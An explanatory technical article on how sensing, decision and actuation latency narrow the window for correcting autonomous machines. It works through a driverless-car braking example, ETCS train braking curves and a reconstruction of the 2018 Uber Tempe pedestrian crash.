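# Intervention windows and latency in the control of robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines

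## What an intervention window is and what uses it up

A machine under automatic control, such as a train, car, drone or robot arm, selects an action before it finishes carrying it out. The intervention window is the time after that selection during which a new command can still change the action with little disruption. After the window closes, a change causes more disruption, and eventually no command can change the action.

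A structural cost is harm or loss that the correction itself causes. Examples are a standing passenger falling because a bus brakes hard, a walking robot toppling over because it freezes in mid-stride, and a workshop having to throw a part away because it halted the cutting machine halfway. This is a working definition, not a standard engineering term, and somebody has to decide in each case which corrections count as "cheap".

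Machines of this kind run on feedback control. *Feedback Systems*, a textbook by Åström and Murray (2008), describes its core as a loop of sensing, computation and actuation. The controller measures what the system is doing, compares that with what it should be doing, computes a correction, applies it, and measures again. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with the setting and turns the heating on or off. Because radiators stay hot after the boiler stops and the sensor warms up late, a thermostat that switches off only at the set temperature overshoots it. Åström and Murray note that a good one switches off a little early. In any feedback loop, corrections arrive late, for a state that has already passed, and if the delay is long enough they make the swings bigger instead of smaller.

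### From event to brake

When a crate falls off a lorry into the path of a driverless car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the car can't respond until a camera has exposed a frame, read it out and sent it to the computer. The time until the computer has usable data is the sensing latency, and it can be the larger share of the total delay. For a roadside system that warns of collisions with cyclists and pedestrians, *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) reports 30.1 ms for all the processing, but 50 to 100 ms for a USB camera to deliver the picture. Full buffers or an overheating device can raise the camera's delay to 150 or 200 ms.

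Next the software has to recognise the crate, work out that the car will hit it, and choose to brake. The time this takes is the decision time, or inference delay when a learned model does the computing. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured a mean of 522 ms from perception to decision on a full-size automated vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Passing messages between programs took about 369 ms of that, more than recognising and planning did. A faster way of sharing data cut the mean to 290 ms, which at 64 km/h shortens an emergency stop by about 4 m.

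Once the command goes out, the brakes take time to respond. The time from command to full effect is the actuation delay. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, also uses the older name "dead time" and expresses the delay mathematically by making the machine's next state depend on its present state and on the command issued some steps ago. So at any moment the car is carrying out old commands, and a new one must wait for those ahead of it. In an emergency, UNECE, the United Nations commission that writes international vehicle rules, allows power-assisted car brakes up to 0.6 s from the first movement of the control to reach the prescribed braking force.

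From here on, latency means the total time from the event to the first physical effect, in this case from the crate landing to the car beginning to slow. It doesn't include the time the braking force then takes to build up. If the force rises steadily over 0.6 s, the car travels about as much farther as it would with an extra 0.3 s of latency.

### Two closing times

The intervention window closes at the last moment when gentle braking can still stop the car before it hits the crate. The point of no return comes later, when even the hardest braking can't prevent the collision. Between these two moments, a command can still prevent the collision, but the car has to brake so hard that passengers lurch forward and the driver behind may not stop in time.

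The arithmetic starts from the stopping distance. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, write it as v²/2a + vL, where v is the speed, a the deceleration and L the delay between sensing and actuation. The car covers vL before anything happens and v²/2a while it brakes. Turned round to give the time left, with D for the distance to the obstacle and τ for the latency, the formula becomes:

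W = (D − v²/2a)/v − τ

The formula subtracts the braking distance from D to get the distance the car can still cover at speed v. It divides that distance by v to get a time in seconds, then subtracts the latency. It assumes a stationary obstacle, constant speed until the brakes act, constant braking afterwards and no swerving.

Let the car decide to hold its 10 m/s at a spot 40 m short of where the crate will land, with a latency of 0.5 s. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 25 m. That leaves 15 m, or 1.5 s of travel, and after the latency 1.0 s. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes only 6.25 m, which leaves 33.75 m and, after the latency, about 2.9 s. If the crate lands within the first 1.0 s, then, the car can stop at no structural cost. For a further 1.9 s it can stop only at a cost, and after that it will hit the crate. (W marks the last useful moment for an event. A command that the computer has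 already worked out can go out a little later, since only the actuation delay still lies ahead of it.)

Now give the car a slower camera that adds another 0.5 s of sensing latency:

| Latency | Correction is free for | Correction is costly for a further | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.5 s | 1.9 s | 3.4 s |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.9 s | 2.9 s |
| 1.0 s | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | 2.4 s |

The extra half second of latency halves the time during which gentle braking is enough, but doesn't change the length of the later period when only hard braking will stop the car. Latency moves the end of both periods earlier by the same amount, so the time between them depends only on the speed and the two braking rates. A slow sensor therefore uses up the time for gentle braking first, and a designer who checks only whether the car can still stop will see the window shrink by about a sixth.

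The free part of the window, while gentle braking is still enough, depends just as much on what counts as gentle. UNECE's guidance for automated lane keeping in Regulation 157 also uses two thresholds, 4 m/s² for comfortable braking and 6 m/s² for maximum braking. Using 4 m/s² instead of 2 gives the car in the example 2.25 s of free correction instead of 1.0 s with no change to the car, so a quoted window means very little without the threshold used to define it.

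The point of no return is easier to determine, because it depends mostly on physics. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how driving models respond to sudden hazards, counts a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking up to 8 m/s² would prevent it. Such cases occurred only at the shortest look-ahead time, 0.5 s, where they made up 22% of the samples in one data set and 28% in the other. The criterion does not depend on the model under test, so a slow model's delay would further reduce the time available for braking. By the formula above, even a car with no latency can stop for an object half a second ahead only if it is travelling at less than 8 m/s.

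### Delay inside the loop

W includes latency only as lost travel. In a running control loop, latency does further harm because every steering command responds to an out-of-date picture. Weng and Yun ran a learned driving policy through two simulated towns and added delay. With 100 ms or less, the car completed 92 to 100% of its routes. At 200 ms, it completed at most about 8% and collided in 83 to 100% of runs. Performance broke down at around 150 ms. At 10 m/s, an extra 100 ms is one metre of travel, which is hardly enough to explain the drop. More likely, the car could no longer hold a steady course. The evidence is thin, though, because there were twelve runs per configuration. The controller also issued commands less often in the slow settings, so the experiment does not separate the effect of delay from that of less frequent commands.

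Åström and Murray give a rule of thumb for how much delay is acceptable when controlling a system that is unstable on its own, such as a pendulum balanced upright on a cart. If a small error grows in proportion to e^(pt), the product of p and the delay should stay below 0.3. In one of their examples, p is 2.68 per second, which allows a delay of about 0.11 s. With a longer delay, no controller gives a comfortable stability margin.

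The usual remedy for delay is prediction. *Control Theory Tutorial* explains that a model of the system can estimate what state the system will be in when the command takes effect. This works if the designer knows the delay, but *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) points out that faults, worn components and the actuators' own dynamics can add delay that the design did not allow for.

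### Why the average is not enough

Suppose 99 out of 100 of the car's responses take 0.47 s and the other takes 3.47 s. The average is still 0.5 s, as in the example, which would leave the car 1.0 s to spare. But if the crate lands when the car is 40 m away, the slow response comes too late for hard braking to prevent a crash. The average doesn't show this risk, because the quick responses lower the average without making the slow one any safer.

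Real software has such spreads in delay even when every part runs on schedule. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes an Autoware configuration in which object tracking runs on a 100 ms timer and control on a 30 ms timer. Data that arrive just after a timer fires wait until it fires again, so the two timers together can add 0 to 130 ms. Yano and Azumi therefore want a time limit on the whole chain from sensor to actuator, not just on each program in it.

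The strictest approach assumes the worst case throughout. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls a following distance safe only if the rear car avoids a collision even when the front car brakes as hard as it can and the rear car keeps accelerating for its entire response time before it brakes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rules that grew out of that definition, uses the maximum response time and requires only comfortable braking from the rear car, not an emergency stop. In the crate example, with an assumed maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², the car covers 5.4 m during the latency, reaches 11.5 m/s and then needs 33.1 m to stop gently. This uses 38.4 m of the available 40 m and shrinks the free window from 1.0 s to 0.16 s.

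That much caution requires a great deal of road, and Yano and Azumi doubt that a fixed worst-case computing time is workable for driving software. Computing time varies with the number of objects in view and with whatever else the processor is doing. A guaranteed upper bound is far too pessimistic, while the longest measured time plus a margin may still be too short. They favour a probabilistic bound, matched to the failure rate that the safety goal tolerates, together with an emergency stop that is certain to run when the bound fails. The software should also detect a coming overrun during the computation. This seems the right way to handle the hundredth response, since a monitor that noticed after one second that no decision had come, and braked hard, would have saved the car. However, this protection adds structure to the system, and it works only while a collision can still be avoided.

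### The price of acting early

A system can avoid acting too late by acting sooner, but it then has to rely on earlier evidence. In the example, gentle braking has to begin 2.5 s before the car would reach the obstacle, and hard braking 0.6 s before. With the latency added, the system has to decide on evidence from 3.0 s before for a gentle stop and 1.1 s before for a hard one. A pedestrian walking towards the kerb can do many things in three seconds, most of them harmless. A system built to correct gently will therefore raise more false alarms, intervening when no harm was coming.

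How bad a false alarm is depends on what the system does. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, considers an occasional needless warning tolerable because the driver remains in charge. Needless hard braking, however, can cause an accident when other traffic follows closely, so SWOV expects designers to lean towards not intervening. If a system errs regularly, drivers switch it off. False alarms are a particular problem for city buses. In *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, a study of automatic emergency braking (AEB), Gong and Wang (2026) list harsh braking and falling acceptance among the consequences.

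Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting for more data before acting. Three more frames from a camera that takes thirty a second add 0.1 s, a tenth of the free window in the example, and may show that the pedestrian has stopped. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) counts deliberate delay among the ordinary sources of delay in control, along with computing and communication, because engineers sometimes hold an action back until conditions are safe or to damp over-correction. Designers can also make early action gentle, so that a false alarm does less harm. One of the two driver models in UNECE's lane-keeping guidance brakes lightly once the gap falls below the comfortable distance and harder as it shrinks further, so an early mistake slows the vehicle slightly without injuring a passenger.

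The right balance depends on how often a given system is wrong, which is hard to find out. Betschinske and Peters (2025) note in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* that an engineer can simulate the same scene with and without the intervention and compare the results. A road recording shows the scene either with the intervention or without it, but not both.

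## Trains: a last braking point recomputed several times a second

Steel wheels have little grip on steel rails, so trains stop slowly. A high-speed train needs several kilometres to stop from full speed, much farther than its driver can see. On many European lines, an on-board computer therefore checks that the driver starts braking in time. The computer is part of the European Train Control System (ETCS), which sends each train data on how far it may run and on the slopes and speed limits along the way. The data reach the train by radio or from balises, transponders fixed between the rails.

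The computer tracks the train's position and speed, calculates its stopping distance, and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't braked in time. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) compares this function to a parachute in its *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020). Some older systems react only when a train passes a red signal, which ERA compares to a parachute opening too close to the ground.

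### Working backwards from the stopping point

To predict how the train would slow down under emergency braking, the computer starts from the place where it must be at a standstill and works backwards. For each stretch of track it adds the deceleration guaranteed by the emergency brake to the effect of the slope:

A_safe(v, d) = A_brake_safe(v) + A_gradient(d)

Here v is the speed and d the position on the track. An uphill slope adds to the deceleration, while a 1% downhill slope reduces it by about 0.1 m/s². If 0.6 m/s² is left, the train may travel at up to 39 km/h at 100 m from the stopping point, 125 km/h at 1,000 m and 300 km/h at about 5.8 km. These speeds form a parabola when plotted against distance, and a new piece of parabola begins wherever the slope or the braking force changes. ERA calls the result the emergency brake deceleration curve.

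The train must not be above this curve when its emergency brake reaches full force, so the order to brake has to go out earlier. For the time in between, the computer makes pessimistic assumptions. If the train is accelerating, it will go on accelerating until the brake has built up, and its true speed is higher than the measured one by a margin for error. Several times a second the computer repeats the calculation and finds the location at which it would have to override the driver at the present speed. Up to four other limits come before that one:

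| Limit | What happens there | What it leaves time for |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | The display invites the driver to brake | Applying the service brake, the one for ordinary stops, before the permitted speed starts to fall |
| Permitted speed | The train is going as fast as it may at that point | Braking late, but still before the computer steps in |
| Warning | A sound alerts a driver who has passed the permitted speed | The rest of the same interval |
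| Service brake intervention (optional) | The computer applies the full service brake | The build-up of the service brake before the emergency limit |
| Emergency brake intervention | The computer applies the emergency brake | The build-up of the emergency brake only |

### Thirteen seconds at 300 km/h

ERA gives the example of a high-speed train running at 300 km/h (83.3 m/s) down a 1% slope, without the optional service brake limit. The driver has 9 s (750 m) between the indication and the permitted speed limit, and another 4 s (333 m) before the computer triggers emergency braking. The emergency brake then takes 2.5 s (208 m) to build up. The train covers 7,513 m from the first indication to standstill, so the computer overrides the driver with 6,430 m still to go. After the build-up, 6,222 m remain for the braking itself and for the safety allowances in the calculation.

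The train's actuation delay of 2.5 s is an equivalent value. It is calculated as if the brake did nothing for 2.5 s and then worked at full force, although the real force rises gradually.

The driver's intervention window lasts up to 13 s after the indication, minus the time the service brake needs to take hold. After that, the train can still stop in time, but only with the emergency brake. ERA says the optional service brake limit exists because too frequent emergency braking can be "damaging for both the rolling stock and the track". This limit marks the last moment at which the computer can avoid emergency braking.

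Avoiding the damage takes extra distance, because the service brake needs time to build up before the train reaches the emergency limit. The computer can use the service brake only if the train has the necessary connection to its brakes. The handbook for ERA's braking-curve calculator (ERA, 2024) also lists a national setting that permits or forbids this use on the approach to a target.

The computer's delay is small by comparison. UNISIG's *Performance Requirements for Interoperability* (2023), a specification from the group of companies that make ETCS equipment, requires the computer to order braking less than 1 s after a complete emergency message arrives. A train at 300 km/h travels 83 m in 1 s. Updating the driver's display may take up to 1.5 s.

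Measurement errors can require a larger margin than that. UNISIG allows a speed error of 2 km/h below 30 km/h, rising linearly to 12 km/h at 500 km/h. At 300 km/h the allowed error is 7.7 km/h, or 2.58%, the figure in ERA's example. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, this error adds about 5% to it. The position error may be as large as 5 m plus 5% of the distance since the last reference point. Five kilometres after a balise, this is 255 m, or three seconds of travel at 300 km/h. The computer moves its intervention limits earlier to allow for this error.

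### A freight train at a third of the speed

ERA's slow-braking freight train needs 2,189 m to stop from 100 km/h. If stopping distance depended only on the square of speed, it would need 835 m, a ninth of the high-speed train's distance. The freight train is 600 m long, and its brakes respond to a change in air pressure that has to travel along the whole train. The emergency brake takes 12.8 s to build up, and at a steady 100 km/h the train covers about 356 m in that time.

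The driver's part of the distance grows too. ERA sets the time between the indication and the permitted speed limit for freight trains at 0.8 times the build-up time of the service brake, plus 4 s. For this train that makes 19.7 s, which implies a service brake with a build-up time of almost 20 s. The other trains in ERA's examples fall in between, all on the same 1% downhill slope:

| Train | Speed | Indication to permitted speed | Permitted speed to emergency limit | Emergency brake build-up | Total distance |
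|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed train | 300 km/h | 9 s | 4 s | 2.5 s | 7,513 m |
| Three-coach passenger train | 160 km/h | 9 s | 4 s | 3.5 s | 2,107 m |
| Freight train, faster brake setting | 160 km/h | 15.3 s | 4 s | 5.0 s | 2,961 m |
| Freight train, slower brake setting | 100 km/h | 19.7 s | 4 s | 12.8 s | 2,189 m |

The freight driver has almost 24 s before the computer intervenes, nearly twice as long as the driver at 300 km/h. Most of the extra time is needed because the brake does little for many seconds after the driver applies it, so the driver can't use that time to think. This delay also means that the optional service brake limit could move the earlier limits back by up to about 545 m on such a train, if almost 20 s of brake build-up had to fit between the service and emergency limits.

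### How much braking can the computer count on?

The deceleration that engineers measure with every brake working and the rails dry is the nominal one. ETCS can't rely on it, because pads and cylinders vary, parts fail and rails get wet. For trains of fixed formation it uses a lower, guaranteed value:

guaranteed = nominal × K_dry × (K_wet + w × (1 − K_wet))

K_dry allows for the scatter in brake performance on dry rails, and K_wet for the loss of braking on a slippery reference surface. The manager of the line uses the weighting factor w to set how much of the wet-rail loss to include. At w = 0 the computer always applies the full loss, and at w = 1 it ignores it. In the 300 km/h example, K_dry lies between 0.79 and 0.83, depending on speed, K_wet is 0.893 and w is 0, so the computer uses only 71 to 74% of the nominal braking in its calculation.

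This margin is large. If the nominal deceleration is 1.0 m/s² (a round figure) and K_dry is 0.81, the guaranteed value leaves about 0.62 m/s² on the 1% downhill slope, and the train needs 5.6 km to stop from 300 km/h once the brake has built up. With the nominal braking it would need 3.9 km. At full speed the train covers the 1.7 km difference in about 20 s, which is longer than the 13 s that the driver gets. The emergency limit is the point of no return only for a train whose brakes perform as badly as the calculation allows, and for most trains on most days the real point comes much later.

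ERA's example sets the confidence level for K_dry at 99.9999999%, which is also the default national value in ERA's 2024 handbook. At this level, no more than about one in a billion emergency brakings on dry rails should give less than the nominal deceleration times K_dry. The confidence level describes braking performance, not the reliability of the ETCS equipment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026) sets a separate target for the equipment of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for random faults on board.

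Engineers can't brake a train a billion times, so they use the Monte Carlo method, simulating the brake system with randomly varying parts to find the deceleration that only the very worst cases miss. CEN's *Railway applications* (2025), a European standard, covers how to derive these values for fixed-formation trains. The layout of the brakes matters a great deal. One failed unit removes a quarter of the braking force on a train with four equal and independent units, but only about 6% on a train with sixteen. An estimate of such a small probability also depends heavily on the model behind it. If one bad batch of brake pads went into every unit, a calculation that treats their faults as independent would greatly underestimate the risk.

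The nine-nines figure also does not cover wet rails. ERA concedes that braking on them is still extremely difficult to model, so K_wet comes from field tests of the equipment that stops the wheels from sliding.

For trains whose make-up changes from day to day, the computer uses less detailed brake data. The driver or the person preparing the train enters a single percentage for its braking power, and a standard formula converts this into a deceleration and a build-up time. ERA calls the results "pure mathematical artefacts", although the railways checked the formula against extensive field tests. The loss of detail can lengthen the calculated braking distance. For the three-coach passenger train, ERA calculated 2,107 m using the train's own brake data and 2,464 m using the percentage, a difference of 357 m.

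### What caution costs the line

With lineside signals, every train starts braking at the same place, so a train with weak brakes has to run more slowly to be able to stop. Under ETCS, it may run at line speed but has to begin braking earlier. The distance from the first indication to the stopping point therefore largely determines how closely trains can follow one another.

At 300 km/h, the 7,513 m in ERA's example take 90 s. To run undisturbed, a train needs at least that much clear track ahead, which alone limits the line to 40 trains an hour. The practical limit is lower because a signalling section counts as clear only after the train ahead has left it and the equipment has reported this. Without the 20 s that the dry and wet factors added in the calculation above, the theoretical limit would rise to about 51 an hour, though no railway would give up the whole margin.

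Early indications can also be false alarms. On lines where trains get their data only from balises, a train can't receive an update that the track ahead has cleared until it passes the next balise. If it reaches its indication limit first, the display shows a braking indication even though every signal is green. Feltz and Niessen describe placing extra balises 300 m before the distant signals, which announce the next main signal, to prevent this from happening routinely. This works only if the train's braking distance and the allowances fit between the extra balise and the main signal, which is harder where fast passenger trains share the line with heavy freight.

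Slope data raise a similar problem. The trackside can send only a limited number of changes in gradient, so engineers have to merge short slopes into longer ones. Using the steepest descent throughout is safe but makes trains brake too early. In a guideline on this work, the ERTMS Users Group (2024) asks for profiles that are safe but avoid this early braking. The on-board calculation is also pessimistic, because it applies the worst gradient found anywhere under the train. Marek and Bartholomeus (2024), in *How can ETCS braking curves be adapted to a more realistic behaviour*, list this and the handling of slippery rails among the points still open for improvement.

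### Trains that are already braking

The ETCS computer can intervene even when a train is braking gently and steadily and would stop 30 m before its limit. *ETCS Braking curves*, from the Czech signalling company AŽD, reports that the company's specialists in automatic driving learned this after asking their ETCS colleagues about such a train.

The calculation places the limits too close to a train that is already braking, because it assumes the train will hold its current speed until the emergency brake has built up. *ETCS Braking curves* (Marek, 2024) gives the example of a 673 m freight train that brakes with 37% of its full service braking and will stop 32 m short of the end of its permitted run. At 67 km/h it has 685 m left and is losing almost 1 km/h every second. In ten seconds it will have slowed to about 57 km/h, and its braking distance from there will be about a quarter shorter,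 but the calculation still uses 67 km/h.

According to Marek, the limits are also stricter than necessary because they assume that the brake always needs the same build-up time. A train that only has to slow from 100 to 90 km/h may reach its new speed before the brake is fully on. European rules adopted in 2023 removed this assumption, and the computer now calculates the build-up time for each target from the difference between the current speed and the target speed. Marek reports that the new method was checked against more than 4,000 measurements and tested in simulator trials with Dutch drivers. Trains can now run at full speed for longer, and drivers don't have to drop below the target speed before they reach the target.

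The calculation still assumes constant speed. AŽD wants the computer to use the measured deceleration and not intervene as long as the train is braking hard enough. The company expects this to increase capacity and probably safety too. At present, a train that needs to stop close to its limit, for instance at a platform, may have to use a release speed, a low speed below which ETCS supervises it less strictly, or the driver may have to override the limit. Both rely more on the driver. Too much caution in the calculation thus leads railways to weaken the protection where the train is closest to danger.

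The argument is good, but a measured deceleration shows only what the brakes are doing now. The driver could release them a moment later, or the wheels could reach a slippery stretch. The computer would detect this within a fraction of a second, but by then the train might already have passed the point at which the old calculation would have ordered emergency braking, and braking force would have to build up again. A safe version of the proposal therefore needs a margin for sudden loss of braking, which would use up some of the gain.

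The Commission's regulation of March 2026 makes ETCS Baseline 4 Release 1 the current specification. It includes the new build-up time but not the use of measured deceleration, which Marek's timeline dates "2027?". Europe's Rail (2025), the EU's rail research partnership, set out a timetable in which ERA recommends the next changes at the end of 2026 and another round is planned for 2028. Its list of topics includes better measurement of distance and speed, which would shrink the error margins, but doesn't mention the braking curves. New rules reach existing trains slowly because the regulation generally exempts those already in service in September 2023 until their owners renew or upgrade the equipment.

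### Automatic driving under the same limits

When software drives the train, ETCS still supervises it. The Commission's regulation treats train protection and automated operation as separate parts of the European signalling system, and ETCS supplies the driving software with data and manages its output. The software decides when to accelerate and when to use the service brake. If it brakes too late, the same emergency limit applies as for a human driver. The emergency brake still works on a train with nobody in the cab, where a warning sound is useless.

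This division keeps the safety requirements on the driving software lower. The regulation allows train protection at most 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, while the same part of the text requires automated operation to meet only the availability and reliability requirements. A fault in the driving software can make a train late or cause a needless emergency stop. The train would pass its limit only if the fault coincided with a failure of ETCS or the brakes.

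Software reacts faster than a person, so it could in principle manage with shorter reaction-time allowances. But ERA lists the driver's reaction times among the values fixed within a given version of ETCS, so the driving software has to keep to limits designed for a human. Shortening the allowances would help some trains more than others. For the slow freight train, the times from the indication to full emergency braking add up to 36.5 s, of which only 8 s is a fixed allowance for the driver and the other 28.5 s come from the brakes.

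## Cars: the 2018 Uber crash and the time a driver needs to take over

The ETCS computer on a train receives the stopping point in advance and applies the brakes if the driver brakes too late. Uber's 2018 test cars reversed these roles. A computer drove and had to find every obstacle with its own sensors, while a person in the driver's seat was supposed to brake if it didn't.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the operator's inattention as the probable cause and lists the company's weak safety practices among the contributing factors. The recorded timings can also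 be used to work out when each chance to avoid the collision ran out.

### From first detection to impact

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at 44 mph (19.7 m/s) when its radar detected the pedestrian, 5.6 s before the impact and about 107 m away. The software tracked her until the crash but kept reclassifying her, mostly on the basis of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light:

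| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
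| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Without the positions that showed the pedestrian crossing the road, the software treated her as either a stationary object or a vehicle following its lane, neither of which would be in the car's way.

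Correctly labeling the victim as a pedestrian would have helped only partly. Uber's software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers and that their training covered jaywalking.

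In the terms used for the driverless car and the crate, the sensing latency was small and the decision time was 4.4 s, more than eight times the average that He and Shi measured on their Autoware vehicle. The delay came from wrong predictions rather than slow computing, so a faster computer would only have made the same errors sooner.

### A second of deliberate waiting

At 1.5 s before the impact, the software planned to steer right, around the object. By 1.2 s that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take deceleration of more than 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of more than 5 m/s³.

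When the software detected an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took control, while it verified the hazard and calculated another path. Uber called this action suppression. The operator received no alert when it began.

Uber told the board that it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The fear had some basis. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These numbers don't prove that needless braking was the cause, because cars waiting in traffic also get hit from behind.

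After the second had passed, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe. The likely reasons are the same fear of needless hard braking and the assumption that an attentive operator would have acted by then.

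This rule had a flaw that could be found without a crash. An emergency was by definition a case in which the permitted braking was not enough. If the obstacle stays in the way, waiting another second at 44 mph brings the car 20 m closer, and the permitted braking falls even further short. The car could therefore brake hard after the wait only if the danger had lessened in the meantime, for example because the pedestrian had moved on. If the danger was real and persisted, the design left the whole emergency response to the operator.

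In Tempe, the one-second delay ended 0.2 s before the impact. The alert sounded when the car was about 3.5 m from the pedestrian. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 s before the impact and braked 0.7 s after it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. It had slowed to that speed mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

### When the chance to stop ran out

The stopping-distance formula gives a deadline for each kind of braking. The figures below are the author's own calculations, not the board's, and assume a steady 44 mph until braking starts, no latency, and a complete stop before the point of impact.

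| Deceleration | If it takes full effect at once | If it builds up at 5 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² (gentle) | 97 m, start by 4.9 s before impact | 101 m, start by 5.1 s |
| 4 m/s² (comfortable, by UNECE's guidance) | 48 m, start by 2.5 s | 56 m, start by 2.9 s |
| 7 m/s² (the software's cap) | 28 m, start by 1.4 s | 41 m, start by 2.1 s |
| 9.0 m/s² (what the car could do on that road) | 21 m, start by 1.1 s | Above the software's cap |

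Within its own limits, the software had to start braking about 2.1 s before the impact to stop in time. If the only limit had been the 7 m/s² cap on deceleration, it could have waited until 1.4 s before. But deceleration could increase at only 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 s to reach the cap. This added 13 m to the stopping distance, most of it covered while the braking was still weak. At the 2.1 s mark, the software was treating the pedestrian as a bicycle riding along the neighbouring lane, and it did not recognise the emergency until 0.9 s later.

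Even without stopping completely, a car can avoid a pedestrian who keeps walking, because slowing down makes it arrive later. But when braking builds up this slowly, the delay is small. Braking that began 1.5 s before the impact would have delayed the car by about 0.2 s, in which a person walks some 30 cm. Within the software's limits, the crash could therefore be avoided only until roughly two seconds before the impact.

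The action suppression came after that, so it did not by itself cause the collision, but it did make the impact faster. In 1.2 s, braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes off ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph. Braking at once would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. The gain is so small because the braking builds up slowly. With the build-up limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, and the same 7 m/s² cap on deceleration, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 23 mph, with roughly a third of the energy.

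Police tests found that the car could brake at up to 0.92 g, or 9.0 m/s², on that road. To stop in time at that rate, it had to be braking fully by 1.1 s before impact, a tenth of a second after the software recognised the emergency. No car's brakes reach full force that quickly, so in practice it was already too late for a complete stop.

The intervention window closed well before the software predicted that the pedestrian would be in the car's path. The software had to start braking within half a second of the first detection if gentle braking means at most 2 m/s², or within 2.7 s if it means at most 4 m/s².

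### What the later changes would have done

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. It had also removed the action suppression in stages, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, and let the car brake hard even when that would only make a crash less severe.

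At the board's request, Uber discussed how these changes might have affected the crash and simulated it with software from September 2018. The new version correctly classified the pedestrian from 88 m away, 4.5 s before impact, and began to brake more than 4 s before impact. From there, a deceleration of about 2.6 m/s² is enough to stop. Better prediction therefore let the simulated car slow down normally, and the rules for emergencies never applied. The simulation is good evidence that Uber fixed this fault but weak evidence about other faults, because the company ran it itself on a crash it already knew in detail.

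Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. But its cars were now driving at 25 mph or less, and a car stops from 25 mph in a third of the distance it needs from 44 mph. The software can therefore track an object for longer before it has to decide whether to brake. Uber's result doesn't show whether false alarms would have increased at 45 mph, the old top speed.

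The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software drove. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to rank two competing commands. Volvo simulated what its system would have done, with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 s before the impact and braked 1.4 s before it. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

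The Volvo system would thus have braked only 0.2 s before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Uber's software then waited, while Volvo's would have braked at once and without the slow build-up. However, the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo specified its pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, just below the speed of the Uber car. A track test supports the result. The British institute Thatcham Research drove a standard XC90 at the speed of the Uber car towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

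### The operator as the backup

Uber's design relied on an attentive operator, and the NTSB examined what one could have done. The car was coming out of a curve when the radar detected the pedestrian, so even a careful driver might have missed her at first. The road straightened 3.9 s before the impact, when the car was 74 m away, and street lights lit the pedestrian's path. According to the board, a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 s would have stopped in time.

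The board's figure looks too strict. It matches the time to impact minus the 2.1 s a full stop takes. But the time to impact assumes the car keeps its speed, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Stopping under full braking takes 21 m, which leaves 53 m, or about 2.7 s of travel, before the driver has to act. Brake build-up shortens this by a few tenths of a second. The correction strengthens the board's conclusion that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time.

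The operator looked down 6 s before the impact and looked up again about 1 s before it. Her phone records showed that a television programme was streaming throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 s without a break.

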